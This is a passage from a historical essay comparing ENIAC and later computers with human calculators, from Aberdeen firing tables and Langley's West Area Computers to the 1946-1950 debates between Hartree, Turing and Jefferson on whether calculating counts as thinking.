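| Addition | 0.2 milliseconds | 1.2 milliseconds | 2 milliseconds |
| Multiplication | 2.8 milliseconds | 4 milliseconds | 6.7 milliseconds |

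With the slower clock, ENIAC did 500 additions a second, a tenth of the speed reporters saw in 1946. Later improvements recovered some of the loss. Clippinger estimated that the conversion cut computing speed by a factor of six overall, though this may overstate the slowdown for problems with many multiplications.

In return, operators could change problems in an hour instead of a day, and programs could be about four times as long. If Clippinger's day was 24 hours, a problem that needed *T* hours of computing under the original system took 24 + *T* hours in total before the conversion and 1 + 6*T* hours after it. The two totals are equal when *T* is 4.6 hours, so the conversion saved time on shorter jobs and lost time on longer ones. A firing table of 3,000 trajectories at 30 seconds each took 25 hours of computing, so its total would have risen from 49 hours to 151.

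The conversion therefore suited scientists with many different problems better than it suited the job the Army had paid for. In February 1949 an official at Aberdeen ordered the staff to change ENIAC back for ballistics. Von Neumann protested that switching to the old system and back would waste too much time, and the staff ignored the order. Clippinger recalled in 1970 that they changed the machine back for a time, but Haigh and colleagues found no sign of this in the log up to August 1949.

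ENIAC worked on 12 problems before the conversion and about 75 between then and August 1952. The rate rose from fewer than one problem every two months to about three, partly because the machine was more reliable and didn't have to be moved.

Ceruzzi says that ENIAC got the chance to calculate firing tables only after it moved to Aberdeen, but gives no year. It had only two production hours a week in December 1947, so it can hardly have been calculating tables routinely before 1948. Weik's date for the end of the worst faults suggests that regular production may not have begun until 1949. ENIAC then became the main machine for calculating all the Army's and Air Force's ballistic tables. By 1953 it was sharing the work with EDVAC and ORDVAC, which were faster and much cheaper to run. The Army switched it off at 11.45 p.m. on 2 October 1955. The Computer History Museum mentions a lightning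 strike, but the Army's own histories give cost as the only reason.

### How many trajectories made ENIAC worth setting up

On Weik's figures, one person took 20 hours over a trajectory and ENIAC took 30 seconds. Two people could not finish a trajectory in half the time by splitting it between them, because each step needed the result of the one before. A room of *k* people could, however, work on *k* trajectories at once. If *n* is the number of trajectories and *S* is ENIAC's setup time in hours, then

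- the people finish after 20 hours for each batch of up to *k* trajectories;
- ENIAC finishes after *S* + *n*/120 hours.

Women who worked in the Philadelphia computing group later said it had between 70 and 100 people, so the following table uses 80. The table also includes the Army's wartime total of 200. The setup times are a working day, a full day and night, and three 40-hour weeks, which is roughly how long Grubbs needed. The last row assumes that the conversion made ENIAC take six times as long to compute a trajectory.

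| Setup time | ENIAC's time per trajectory | Trajectories needed to beat one person | To beat 80 people | To beat 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 30 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 hours | 30 seconds | 2 | 81 | 201 |
| 120 hours | 30 seconds | 7 | 481 | 1,201 |
| 1 hour, after conversion | 3 minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, eighty people compute 480 trajectories in six batches, which take 120 hours, while ENIAC takes 124 hours. One more trajectory requires a seventh batch, which brings the people's total to 140 hours, but it adds 30 seconds to ENIAC's.

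A firing table needed about 3,000 trajectories, so ENIAC would have been faster on every row. The entries of 1 overstate its advantage, though, because they leave out the time spent checking the setup. The six women checked theirs by calculating a trajectory by hand, so for a single trajectory with a new setup, the people checking ENIAC would have had the answer before the machine did.

The calculation also assumes that ENIAC kept running once its operators had set it up. In December 1947, its two hours of production a week would have been enough for 240 trajectories. In a 40-hour week, 80 people would have completed 160, and the Army's wartime staff of 200 would have completed 400. That staff would therefore still have produced more than ENIAC almost two years after the demonstration. At 100 hours a week, ENIAC could complete 2,000 trajectories even if each took three minutes, five times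 as many as the 200 people.

### More arithmetic than all humanity

The Computer History Museum suggests that ENIAC may have done more arithmetic in its decade of use than all of humanity had done before it. History of Information repeats the claim as an estimate, without giving its origin.

The total number of operations ENIAC performed depends on how many hours it worked. The National Museum of the United States Army gives more than 70,000 hours, and U.S. Army Ordnance gives 80,223, at about 5,000 operations a second. About 86,000 hours passed between the start of December 1945 and the shutdown, and ENIAC was off for some 6,000 of them during the move. That leaves about 80,000 hours when it could have been switched on, so the Ordnance figure must include the time its staff spent on repairs. Six years at 100 trouble-free hours a week comes to about 31,000 hours.

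The speed is also too high, since an addition took six times as long after April 1948. The next table compares three estimates with the output of a million clerks, each doing 1,000 additions a day for 300 days a year. That daily rate is the one usually given for de Prony's workers.

| Hours | Additions a second | Total additions | Time for a million clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,223 | 5,000 | 1.44 trillion | 4.8 years |
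| 70,000 | 5,000 | 1.26 trillion | 4.2 years |
| 31,200 | 833 | 94 billion | 4 months |

The figure of a million clerks is a guess, because nobody counted them, but the result doesn't depend on it. A hundred million people each adding up ten prices a day would have done the same amount of arithmetic. Merchants, tax collectors and shopkeepers had been doing arithmetic for thousands of years before 1945, so the claim is almost certainly false.

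The claim could be true if it covered only long scientific calculations by people whose job was to compute. An office of 200 people working at de Prony's rate would do 60 million additions a year and need almost 1,600 years to reach even the lowest total in the table. De Prony's logarithms, calculated twice at five additions each, come to only about 4 million additions.

### Work that a team could not share

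Ceruzzi argues that relay machines could be rated by the number of people they could replace, but that this rating was meaningless for ENIAC. He compares ENIAC with a modern locomotive, which has the power of hundreds of horses but does a job they could not do, because nobody could get them all to pull together. He thinks very large teams of human computers would have failed for the same reason, and that ENIAC was built for a task beyond them.

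He is wrong about the task, because human computers and differential analysers produced the Army's wartime firing tables. Firing tables are also a poor example of work that is hard to coordinate, because each trajectory is a separate calculation. In principle, 2,400 people could have matched ENIAC's original output with little need to talk to one another. They would have needed supervisors, forms and space, but the Army was already managing 200 people.

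The argument is much stronger for a single long calculation. The Army would have waited 20 hours for the first trajectory however many people it hired. A weather forecast is useful only if it is finished before the weather it predicts, and the conditions at each place depend on what was happening at neighbouring places a moment earlier. A team could divide the map among its members, but they would have to exchange results after every step, and the slowest person would hold up all the others.

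In 1950 a group from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton ran the first weather forecasts on ENIAC. The problem was far too big for the machine's memory, so after each run McAllister and her colleagues printed the results, sorted the punched cards into a new order and fed them back in. A 24-hour forecast took about a day to produce.

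## Human calculators after ENIAC

A review in The New Atlantis of David Alan Grier's history of human computers dates the machines' takeover to shortly after the war, but many employers kept their human computers much longer. In the mid-1950s Kathleen Wicker, who worked for the agency that became NASA, was assigned to work on one of its first electronic computers. She hardly knew what a computer was ("I thought it was a woman"), she says in the National Women's History Museum's *Women and Computing*.

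### Los Alamos and Langley

ENIAC's first job was a Los Alamos problem, yet Los Alamos kept its hand-computing group after 1945. It had no electronic computer and had to borrow time on other organisations' machines. Lazarus and colleagues report that, after ENIAC, it used an IBM machine in New York in 1948, one at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington in 1951, and two of the early commercial UNIVACs. Lewis explains, in an article on MANIAC, the computer the laboratory eventually built, that in 1948 there was effectively no industry from which to buy a computer.

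MANIAC became fully operational in March 1952 and did 10,000 operations a second. Implosion calculations that had taken several months on punched-card machines took a few days on MANIAC. Nicholas Metropolis, who ran the project, hung an abacus in a glass case near the machine, with a sign telling people to break the glass in an emergency. Archer finds that the staff used Marchant desk calculators extensively for smaller calculations into the early 1950s.

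Human computers lasted longer at the Langley laboratory in Virginia, the main research centre of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became part of NASA in 1958. Langley set up a pool of five women in 1935 to take over arithmetic from its engineers. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) reports 75 women in 1942 and about 400 trained there by 1946, though not all 400 worked there at once. According to a 1942 document, the computers did more in a morning than an engineer alone could finish in a day, but it isn't clear how many computers that took.

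Much of their work was reading measurements and plotting results rather than arithmetic. In a wind tunnel, rows of liquid-filled tubes showed the air pressure at different points on a model, and a camera photographed them. The human computers read the liquid heights off the film with magnifying glasses, did the calculations on a Friden or Marchant calculator, and plotted the results on graph paper. An electronic computer could take over the calculations, but somebody still had to read the film and type in the numbers. Langley acquired its first large computer, a Bell machine that ran on punched tape, in 1947. Human computers worked there into the 1970s according to McLennan and Gainer, and into the 1980s according to another NASA page.

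The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California had employed women as computers since 1936. JPL's *When Computers Were Human* (2016) makes the stronger claim that in the early days of space exploration people were "much more powerful" than machines for many tasks, including rapid trajectory calculations. ENIAC was already far faster than people at individual operations in 1946, so the claim can't be true of operation speed, but it may well be true of the total time to get an answer when an engineer needed one trajectory and nobody had written the program.

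Trust was another reason to keep human computers. Holland, who wrote about the JPL women for History.com, says most male engineers in the American space programme of the 1950s thought electronic computers less reliable than human calculations. Katherine Johnson had joined Langley as a human computer in 1953. Before John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth in 1962, he asked for her to check the figures for his flight. National Geographic's *NASA's West Area Computers* quotes him as saying, "Get the girl to check the numbers."

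### A month to program, three weeks by hand

Small jobs probably stayed with people because writing a program could take longer than doing the calculation on a desk calculator. *Computers at CERN* (Beck, 1964), a paper from the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, describes a physicist who hears that a computer can do a calculation in a minute, but that the program will take a month to write. With a desk calculator and a quiet room, the physicist could finish in three weeks.

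For a single calculation, the physicist is right to refuse the computer. Doing the same calculation for two sets of numbers takes six weeks by hand, but a month and two minutes by computer. Beck concluded that this had limited computers to calculations that were too long to do by hand or that somebody needed repeatedly.

Programming languages such as Fortran and Mercury Autocode changed this by letting physicists write out a problem in something close to ordinary mathematical notation, which the computer translated into its own instructions. CERN's Fortran courses usually lasted about three weeks, as long as the hand calculation in Beck's example, but a physicist had to take the course only once. By 1964 more than 80 physicists and engineers at CERN were writing their own programs.

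Insurance companies faced the same choice. In 1952 the actuary Malvin Davis told a meeting of the Society of Actuaries that electronic computers were now reliable enough for the daily work of an insurance office. But they could not sort records much more cheaply than punched-card machines could, or update policy files at a reasonable cost.

The machines did better at calculating tables. Another report from the Society of Actuaries describes a company that used a computer to calculate the premiums and nonforfeiture values (what policyholders can still claim if they stop paying) for its rate book of September 1955. Committees of two to four people had written the programs, and the company used cost studies to decide which other jobs were worth programming. Like a firing table, a rate book contains pages of numbers produced from one set of formulas.

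Offices became the computer's main users in the mid-1950s, according to *Chromium Plated Tabulator*, a history of early business computing. But large companies had used punched-card machines for office work for decades, so many of the new computers replaced older machines rather than people with desk calculators.

### The Tokyo abacus match

Nine months after the Army dedicated ENIAC, its newspaper *Stars and Stripes* sponsored a contest in Tokyo between a Japanese abacus and an electric desk calculator. Private Thomas Wood, who had won a competition for the most expert calculator operator in Japan, used the machine. Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, a champion from the savings bureau of the Japanese postal ministry, used the abacus. The table gives average times from the results in Kojima's *The Japanese Abacus, Its Use and Theory*.

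| Task | Heats | Abacus | Desk calculator | Point to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 50 numbers of 3 to 6 digits | 2 | 75 seconds | 119 seconds | Abacus |
| 5 subtractions, numbers of 6 to 8 digits | 3 | 60 seconds | 89 seconds | Abacus |
| 5 multiplications | 3 | 106 seconds | 112 seconds | Calculator |
| 5 divisions | 3 | 87 seconds | 91 seconds | Abacus |
| 15 mixed problems | 1 | 81 seconds | 86 seconds | Abacus |

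The abacus won by four points to one. The calculator's only point came in multiplication, even though Matsuzaki was slightly faster there too. Each man won one of the three heats, and Kojima's table marks both as defeated in the remaining heat. Accuracy may have decided the point, since Wood got 13 of the 15 multiplications right and Matsuzaki got 12.

Kojima dates the match to 12 November 1946, but the Slide Rule Museum's *The $1 Lightning Calculator* dates it to 11 November. The 11th is probably right, since the *Nippon Times* reported that the match took place on a Monday. A newspaper caption, Utah Digital Newspapers' *Ancient Machine Wins*, gives the abacus an average lead of about 30 seconds, but the lead averages 17 seconds over the twelve heats in Kojima's table.

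Matsuzaki won easily only at addition and subtraction, where most of the work is entering the numbers. Fifty numbers of three to six digits contain roughly 225 digits, which Matsuzaki entered at about three a second and Wood at about two. Moving the beads of an abacus enters a number and adds it at once, whereas Wood had to press the keys and then make the machine add. In multiplication and division, the machine did more calculation for each digit Wood entered, and Matsuzaki's lead almost disappeared.

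ENIAC could have read 50 such numbers from seven cards in about four seconds and added them in a hundredth of a second. But somebody would first have had to punch the numbers onto the cards at a keyboard, with no obvious advantage over Wood.

Neither man was very accurate. Each got 40 of 45 answers right in the subtraction, multiplication and division heats. An office would have had to check every answer, and the match did not time that. Kojima, whose book teaches the abacus, writes that a Japanese tradesman would easily beat a Western accountant with an adding machine. That claim goes well beyond the evidence of a match between two champions, one of them Japanese.

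### Wim Klein at CERN

CERN's theorists hired Willem "Wim" Klein, a Dutch mental calculator who had performed in circuses. CERN's *A human computer* (1967) dates his post in the Theory Division from November 1958, a month after the laboratory installed its first electronic computer, a Ferranti Mercury.

Frans Cerulus, who tested Klein for the job, remembers him arriving before the Mercury did. In CERN's *Remembering Wim Klein*, Cerulus says two British women with desk calculators were already doing complex calculations for the laboratory, but other groups kept them busy. Cerulus asked Klein to calculate one line of a table the women had made. Klein took a minute, and his answer disagreed with the table. He did it again, going red in the face, and got the same result. Cerulus then worked it out twice on a desk calculator, which took about ten minutes, and found that the women had made a mistake.

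Klein therefore calculated one line of one table about five times as fast as a young physicist with a desk calculator. Cerulus described the women as experts but never timed them, so nobody knows how much faster Klein was than the people who did this for a living.

Klein had memorised the multiplication table up to 100 and the logarithms of the numbers from 2 to 100. One of his first jobs was to turn a published table of decimals back into exact fractions. He could see, for example, that 0.92308 is 12/13. (Cerulus remembers the answer as 11/13, but that is 0.84615.) Someone without his gift would have had to calculate the whole table again.

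ENIAC could multiply far faster than Klein more than a decade before CERN hired him, yet Beck wrote in 1964 that computers had taken "some time" to catch up with him. Klein was useful because a theorist could walk into his office with a small problem and leave with the answer. Beck added cheerfully that Klein had now learned to program. Cerulus remembers Klein as rather unhappy in those years, because the calculations had become too complicated for him and he had to learn programming to keep up. He was happiest when he could perform for an audience again.

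### Shakuntala Devi and the Univac

On 24 January 1977 Shakuntala Devi, an Indian stage calculator, found the 23rd root of a 201-digit number before an audience at Southern Methodist University in Dallas. The answer, 546,372,891, took her 50 seconds. Hinduism Today's *Shakuntala Devi* (2000) reports that a Univac 1108 computer needed 62 seconds, after days of programming. Smithsonian Magazine's *Math Prodigy Shakuntala Devi, the Human Computer, Dies at 83* reports that the same machine took 30 seconds longer than Devi. A Dallas newspaper of the time named a different model, the Univac 1101, which dates from 1951.

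Magnusson (2016) argues in *Shakuntala Devi* that Devi did not beat a computer, because the two were solving different problems. The computer multiplied 546,372,891 by itself repeatedly to produce the 201-digit number, while Devi worked backwards from that number, knowing that the answer was a whole number.

Finding a root is much easier when the answer is known to be a whole number. A psychologist once tested Devi with the cube root of 61,629,875, which can be found without long arithmetic. The cube of 400 is 64,000,000, so the root is a little below 400. The number ends in 5, so its root must also end in 5, which gives 395.

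Devi never explained her method, but Magnusson shows how the same approach works for the 23rd root.

1. The number has 201 digits and begins 916748, so its logarithm is about 200.96225.
2. Dividing by 23 gives 8.73749, which is the logarithm of the root. The 8 means that the root has nine digits.
3. The number with the logarithm 0.73749 is about 5.4637, so the root begins 54637.
4. The 201-digit number ends in 6771. Of all the possible four-digit endings, only 2891 gives 6771 when raised to the 23rd power, so the root ends in 2891.

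The other 191 digits make no difference. Doing this without paper was still remarkable, since it takes many memorised logarithms and endings. But the difficulty depends more on the number of digits in the answer than on the size of the number whose root is taken. Klein took 2 minutes 43 seconds to find the 73rd root of a 500-digit number in August 1976, according to CERN, and that root has only seven digits. The year before, he had needed more than ten minutes for a problem almost the same as Devi's, according to The Wire Science's *Remembering Shakuntala Devi, Who Did Much More Than Solve Math Problems*.

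The 50 seconds may also leave out part of her working time. Writing the number on a blackboard took four minutes, according to The Logical Indian's *Shakuntala Devi the Human Computer*, and Magnusson points out that she could have started as soon as the first six digits were written.

The computer's time is just as doubtful. If the Univac multiplied in blocks of nine digits, getting from the first power to the 23rd would take 1 + 2 + … + 22 = 253 multiplications of one block by another. Even ENIAC, at its original speed, could have done these in 0.7 seconds. If the Univac took a minute, it must have spent nearly all of it on something else, such as loading the program or printing the result. The comparison is therefore between a person's time for finding a root and a machine's time for mostly non-arithmetic work, and it does not show which was faster at either task.

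### What became of the human computers

Many of the women whose later careers we know about became programmers. Lewis counts about ten people on MANIAC's software team at Los Alamos, roughly half of them women who had been human computers. These women already knew how to break a problem into steps that someone else could follow. One of them, Mary Tsingou, wrote the program for a famous early physics experiment run entirely on the computer.

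Sex had a lot to do with who got this work. At Langley in the 1940s, a junior computer earned $1,440 a year and a chief computer $3,200. Men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers, at $2,600. Physics Today's *What it took to be a NASA computer* (2017) notes that women were usually cheaper to hire because they had fewer alternatives. Holland writes that when electronic computers arrived at JPL, the men dismissed programming as women's work and left the new IBM machines to the women. That prejudice gave the women a way into a field that was about to grow enormously.

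Black women had fewer choices. Langley began recruiting them in the 1940s, after President Roosevelt banned racial discrimination in federal hiring, but it put them in a separate unit, the West Area Computers, and assigned them separate tables in the cafeteria. McLennan and Gainer describe a woman whom Langley hired for its chemistry division but then sent to the West Area unit because the division did not employ African Americans. Miriam Mann had a degree in chemistry but still had to take a chemistry course that Langley required of its Black computers.

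Langley closed the unit on 5 May 1958. *Memo from NACA Associate Director Floyd L. Thompson Regarding the Dissolution* (Thompson, 1958) lists new posts for the unit's ten remaining members. Nine went to research sections, most of which worked with wind tunnels or in other areas of aerodynamics. Only Dorothy Vaughan, who had run the unit since 1949, went to a computing branch. The National Archives, which holds the memo, says she worked as a programmer until she retired in 1971. According to a NASA biography of Vaughan, many of the former West Computers joined a new computing division with her. The memo does not show a general move into programming, though some may have joined the division later or left the unit before it closed.

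None of the ten lost her job that day. This is weak evidence about human computers elsewhere, because the American space programme was about to expand and needed people who could handle data. McLennan and Gainer also drew on interviews with former computers, many of whom had stayed for decades. Women who left early, or whose employers had no other work for them, are much less likely to appear in such a history.

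Langley still used the job title "computer" in 1967, when it hired Christine Darden, who had already studied programming at college. She spent five years computing and programming without a promotion, then transferred to research on sonic booms and became an engineer with a doctorate.

### The pocket calculator

Pocket electronic calculators went on sale in the early 1970s. They multiplied electronically, as ENIAC had, but nobody had to program them, so they suited the small jobs still done by desk calculators and people like Klein. In 1978, Lazarus and colleagues wrote that electronic calculators had largely replaced the slide rule, the standard personal calculating device at Los Alamos in the 1940s.

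They saw a danger in this. J. Carson Mark, who had headed the laboratory's theoretical division, warned that a computer's results could be "downright dangerous" unless someone had first roughly estimated the answer. Scientists had routinely made such estimates when they trusted computers less.

A pocket calculator is a tool, like the Arithmometer. Matsuzaki led at addition because he entered digits faster, so he would probably have kept most of that lead against someone using a calculator in 1975. Calculators spread because they let people without his training multiply and divide. Japanese education officials sharply cut abacus lessons in the late 1970s. The NZ Herald reports that they wanted to improve the population's scientific and technological skills, so cheap calculators may have been only part of the reason.

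By 1940, Aberdeen's differential analyser outperformed people at calculating trajectories, but neither it nor ENIAC six years later was any use to a shopkeeper adding up a bill or an engineer with one multiplication to do. Most people waited about another thirty years for their own electronic machine. Employers switched to computers at different times in between, depending on the size of their calculations and how often they repeated them. Los Alamos had moved its largest problems to borrowed computers before 1950, and an insurance company was calculating its premiums by computer in 1955. Langley, which needed people to read film and plot graphs as well as calculate, still had human computers when the pocket calculator arrived.

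## Whether calculating was thinking

Every date given so far is for arithmetic. People who cite ENIAC as a precedent for AI usually want a date for thinking, and a date for arithmetic gives them that only if calculating is a kind of thinking. Many newspapers assumed it was when they introduced ENIAC in February 1946. The Army and the machine's inventors denied it, and over the next four years several British scientists publicly debated whether any machine could think.

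### The headlines of February 1946

On 15 February the *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* ran the headline "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein". Other papers that day called ENIAC a "wonder brain", a "magic brain" and a "robot brain". On the 19th the *Philadelphia Record* advised children to tear up their books because the machine was going to end maths. Martin, who collected these headlines, also found sober ones, such as "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering" in the *New York Times*.

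Her collection consists of 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles, all from the papers of a lawsuit over ENIAC. She analysed mainly the headlines, and some are easy to misread. She lists "Mechanical Mathematician 'Brain Child' of Hopkins Man" among those that describe ENIAC as a brain, but the headline only means that someone from Johns Hopkins University invented the machine.

The War Department's press release called ENIAC a "mathematical robot", but never a brain. It added that the machine "cannot do creative thinking", and that the country needed mathematicians, physicists and engineers more than ever to analyse problems and set them up. Mauchly said much the same to the *Baltimore Sun*. That October he told a school pupil who had written to him that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic". *Time* called ENIAC the "latest and greatest mechanical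 brain", but explained that it did nothing mysterious, since even the hardest mathematical problem breaks down into adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the engineers presented ENIAC as an autonomous, intelligent machine and so concealed the women who operated it. The press release contradicts the first claim but supports the second. It names five men behind the project and no women. It also assigns the job of setting up problems to "the mathematician, physicist or engineer", although Betty Snyder and Jean Jennings set up the program the reporters saw.

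The *Baltimore Sun* ran the headline "100-Year Problem Done in 2 Hours". The Army had said in its release that ENIAC's first problem would have taken trained human computers 100 person-years, and that the machine finished it in two weeks, including two hours of electronic computing. At 40 hours a week, 100 person-years is 208,000 hours, so ENIAC was about 100,000 times as fast as one person if we count only the two hours, and 2,600 times as fast if we count two 40-hour weeks. People spent the rest of the two weeks reviewing the results and the details of the operation, the kind of work the Army still regarded as thinking.

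### Hartree's objection

Douglas Hartree, who had used ENIAC that summer, described it in *Nature* on 12 October 1946 under the title "ENIAC, An Electronic Calculating Machine". On 1 November *The Times* of London ran an article headed "An Electronic Brain". A London dispatch of the same date, which the New Zealand *Press* printed as *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), reported a speech by Admiral Lord Mountbatten to Britain's radio engineers. He said that machines then in development would exercise choice and judgement, until then human prerogatives, and that one might even play chess.

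Hartree protested in a letter to *The Times*, published on 7 November. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) quotes its central sentence: "These machines can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". In a 1949 book he argued more fully that the designer and the operator do all the thinking beforehand, and that the machine follows their instructions exactly, even where it seems to use "judgment". For example, ENIAC stopped a trajectory at the ground only because somebody had set it up to do so.

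Hartree had since found support in Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

This answers the headlines well, but it raises a difficulty about people. When Edwin Dunkin filled in forms at Greenwich to calculate the position of Mercury, he was doing exactly what he had been told to do. If following instructions rules out thinking, Dunkin wasn't thinking either. If he was, his thinking must have been something other than carrying out the steps, such as paying attention or noticing that a number looked wrong.

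On the day of Hartree's letter, the *Daily Telegraph* published interviews with him and with Alan Turing, the British mathematician then designing a computer for the National Physical Laboratory. Turing expected that, possibly in 30 years, asking a machine a question would be as easy as asking a man. According to Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, Hartree said that the fashion for decrying human reason was "a path which leads straight to Nazism". Martin quotes an American newspaper that attributed the remark to Turing, but it fits Hartree much better, since Turing spent the next few years arguing for machine intelligence.

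Turing and Hartree did not disagree about ENIAC. In a lecture of February 1947, Turing accepted that people had so far used computers only for jobs they had thought out in detail. He asked whether this was always necessary, and said he wanted a machine that could learn from experience. Hartree allowed in his book that someone might build such a machine, and denied only that any existing or planned machine could learn.

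### The human computer in Turing's machine

Turing had been thinking about human computers for ten years. In his 1936 paper on computable numbers, "computer" meant a person with a pencil, and he wanted to know what such a person could calculate by following fixed rules. He imagined the person working on a strip of paper divided into squares, with one symbol in each square. The person's next step depends only on the symbols in view and on what Turing called the person's state of mind. He argued that a person can tell only a limited number of symbols and states of mind apart, so one could write out a complete table of what to do in each case, which a machine could then follow.

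Long addition shows how little the state of mind has to contain. Someone adding 34,957 and 70,764 from right to left has to remember only whether there is a one to carry.

| Column | Digits to add | Carry in mind | Digit to write | Carry to remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 + 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
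| Ten thousands | 3 + 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundred thousands | None | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A person adding two numbers column by column can meet 100 possible pairs of digits and be in one of two states of mind, carrying a one or not. A table of 200 lines therefore covers every sum of two numbers, however long they are.

Turing also found a way to do without the state of mind. A human computer can stop at any point and leave a note explaining how to continue, so that somebody else can take over. In this example the note would say "carry one". The crews at Los Alamos did much the same when one shift took over another's half-finished deck of cards.

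It follows that a machine can do any calculation that a person can do by fixed rules. The argument describes people only while they are following rules, so it doesn't show that they are machines of this sort. Daston quotes Dunkin's account of his first morning at Greenwich, when he kept "doubting whether what I was doing was correct", and no line of the table corresponds to his doubt. The argument also doesn't show that a machine with the right table is thinking. To extend it from the human computer to the mind in general, one has to assume that everything a mind does could go into such a table.

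In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) used the same comparison to explain electronic computers to philosophers. The human computer follows a book of rules and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". The machine's store corresponds to the person's paper and rule book, its executive unit does the individual operations, and its control makes sure it obeys the rules in the right order. Turing admitted that the rule book was a convenient fiction, because real human computers remember what they have to do. To program a machine to do their work, a programmer has to ask them how they do it and translate the answer into instructions.

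### Berkeley and Jefferson

Edmund Berkeley, an American writer on computers, agreed with the headlines and titled his 1949 book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. In a passage quoted by Infostory's *This Day In Information* (2010), he compared the new machines to a brain "made of hardware and wire instead of flesh and nerves" because they handled information with great speed and skill. *Giant Brains* gives extracts from his chapter on ENIAC, which calls the machine "he" and says that in February 1946 he "began to earn his own living by electronic thinking". Another machine that Berkeley counted as a giant brain needed ten people, including four mathematicians, to keep it running day and night.

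If handling information is thinking, as Berkeley defined it, then ENIAC did think, but so did many earlier machines, including a Comptometer adding up a shop's takings. Berkeley counted a differential analyser among his mechanical brains. By his definition, Aberdeen's analyser had overtaken people at one kind of thinking by 1940 at the latest.

Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at the University of Manchester, set a far higher standard. In his Lister Oration in London on 9 June 1949, he said he would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. He added that no machine could feel "grief when its valves fuse". He also said that an ingenious mechanical tortoise might fool a person but would not fool another tortoise for long.

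Jefferson's examples were poetry, music, emotion and sex. Machines had already beaten people at arithmetic, and he evidently didn't think this needed an answer. No machine could pass his test by performance alone, because it could write a good sonnet and still fail if it felt nothing.

*The Times* asked the Manchester computing laboratory, where Turing by then worked, for a response, and quoted him on 11 June. He said he did not think "you can even draw the line about sonnets", though the comparison was a little unfair because another machine would appreciate a machine's sonnet better. The *British Medical Journal* supposed that he was not entirely serious. Jefferson described his lecture as "a protest against jumping to conclusions" in a 1960 postscript, quoted in Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*.

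### Turing's replies of 1950

Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and in his 1950 paper he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

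One of Turing's sample questions is the sum in the table above. The contestant pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. You get this answer if you forget to carry the one into the hundreds column. De Prony's calculators made that sort of mistake more than any other. Turing pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. For the same reason, a machine pretending to be a man has to hide the skill at arithmetic that so impressed the newspapers in 1946.

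Turing replied to Jefferson that nobody feels another person's emotions either. By Jefferson's standard, taken strictly, we could not know that anyone else thinks, and Turing was sure that Jefferson did not want to go that far. In practice, an examiner finds out whether students understand something or have "learnt it parrot fashion" by questioning them aloud, and one could question a machine about its sonnet in the same way. Such questioning also separates calculating from understanding in people. De Prony's workers calculated logarithms correctly but might not have been able to explain what a logarithm was.

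One of Turing's two answers to Lovelace, as *Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023) recounts, was that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* calls it peculiar that Turing turned a point about originating something into one about surprising him. The criticism is fair, since any calculation long enough to be worth doing may surprise the person who set it up. ENIAC's results on the hydrogen bomb were bad news to Edward Teller, although the machine had only followed the physicists' instructions.

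Turing's other answer, which he had also given in 1947 and which takes up about a quarter of the paper, was that a machine could learn. If a machine changes its own instructions in response to experience, the people who built it may no longer know how to order it to do what it does, so Lovelace's description no longer applies. Gonçalves finds no mention of learning in Turing's writings on machine intelligence before the interviews of November 1946, and suggests that Hartree's objection pushed him towards it. The dates are consistent with this, though Turing could have had the idea earlier without writing it down.

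Robin Gandy, Turing's friend and only doctoral student, remembered that Turing wrote the 1950 paper as propaganda, to persuade people that computers were "not merely calculating engines" but were capable of intelligent behaviour. In saying "merely", Gandy ranked calculating below intelligence, as Hartree and Jefferson had. Of the four men, only Berkeley held that a machine was thinking when it calculated.

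### How calculating lost its standing

Daston explains why so many educated people had come to agree on this. Her argument covers the years from about 1800 to 1970 and has three stages.

At first, people saw skill with numbers as a sign of a good mind. Universities taught arithmetic as one of the liberal arts, and people told stories about how quickly Euler, Gauss and Ampère had calculated as children, because they thought this speed showed that the children would become great mathematicians.

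Then employers divided the work. De Prony called his lowest tier's work "purely mechanical", although they used nothing more complicated than a quill pen. In *An interview with Lorraine Daston*, Daston tells Gross that "mechanical" had been a word for low-status manual work since the Middle Ages. The clumsy workmen who put on a play in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* are "rude mechanicals". During the French Revolution, the mathematician Condorcet advised schools against teaching multiplication tables by rote, because that would be merely mechanical.

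In the last stage, from about 1870, reliable machines did the calculating and the work became mechanical in both senses. Daston argues that this lowered people's opinion of human calculators without raising their opinion of the machines. Calculating prodigies appeared in variety theatres, and psychologists such as Binet treated their gift as a matter of memory and attention. With accurate machines, employers also no longer needed careful minds to get correct sums.

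Daston adds that the work had not become mindless. Georges Bolle of the French railways thought operators could punch cards for at most six and a half hours a day and fourteen days in a row each month. Psychologists of the time regarded sustained attention to a dull task as the highest expression of consciousness, and operators were exercising it all day in a job that employers had come to think of as mechanical.

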